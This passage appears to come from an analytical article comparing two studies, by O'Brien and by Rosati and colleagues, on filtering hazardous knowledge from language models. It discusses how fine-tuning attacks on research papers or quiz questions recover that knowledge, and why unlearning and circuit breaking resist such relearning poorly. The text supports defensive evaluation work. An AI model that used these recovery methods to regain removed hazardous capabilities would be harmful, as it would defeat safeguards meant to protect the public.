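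The same figures can also be read as more favourable to filtering. On the held-out questions, the rescaled filtered model was still 6 points behind the unfiltered one. Its accuracy was 15 points lower on held-out questions than on training questions, against 9 points for the unfiltered model, which suggests that it relied more on memorizing answers. With three runs each and only 100 held-out questions, the true gap could be zero or more than 10 points. The comparison also rescaled only the filtered model, with the aim of speeding it up. An attacker could try to speed up the unfiltered model too, so a fair test would compare the fastest form of each.

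The two studies also used very different attacks. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on research papers and tested on questions that are hard to answer without knowledge. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned on quiz questions, drawn from the full set that includes the 405 with telltale options, so some of the improvement could come from learning how to take the test. That explanation applies to both models, and even if it is right, slow recovery does not prove ignorance. But the experiment does not show that rescaling would have overcome the filtered models' resistance to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on research papers. O'Brien and colleagues had warned that other attacks would probably recover more than theirs did.

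On either reading, a relative guarantee offers limited protection against hazardous knowledge. A model that exactly unlearned everything the strong filter removed would relearn it just as a filtered model does. Under the quiz attack, the filtered model first reached 60 per cent on the training questions after 150 steps of four questions each, or 125 steps once rescaled. To promise a longer recovery time, the developer would need a defence that makes even a filtered model harder to teach. O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking to their filtered models, which made them more robust to prompts containing worked examples but improved their resistance to fine-tuning slightly at best.
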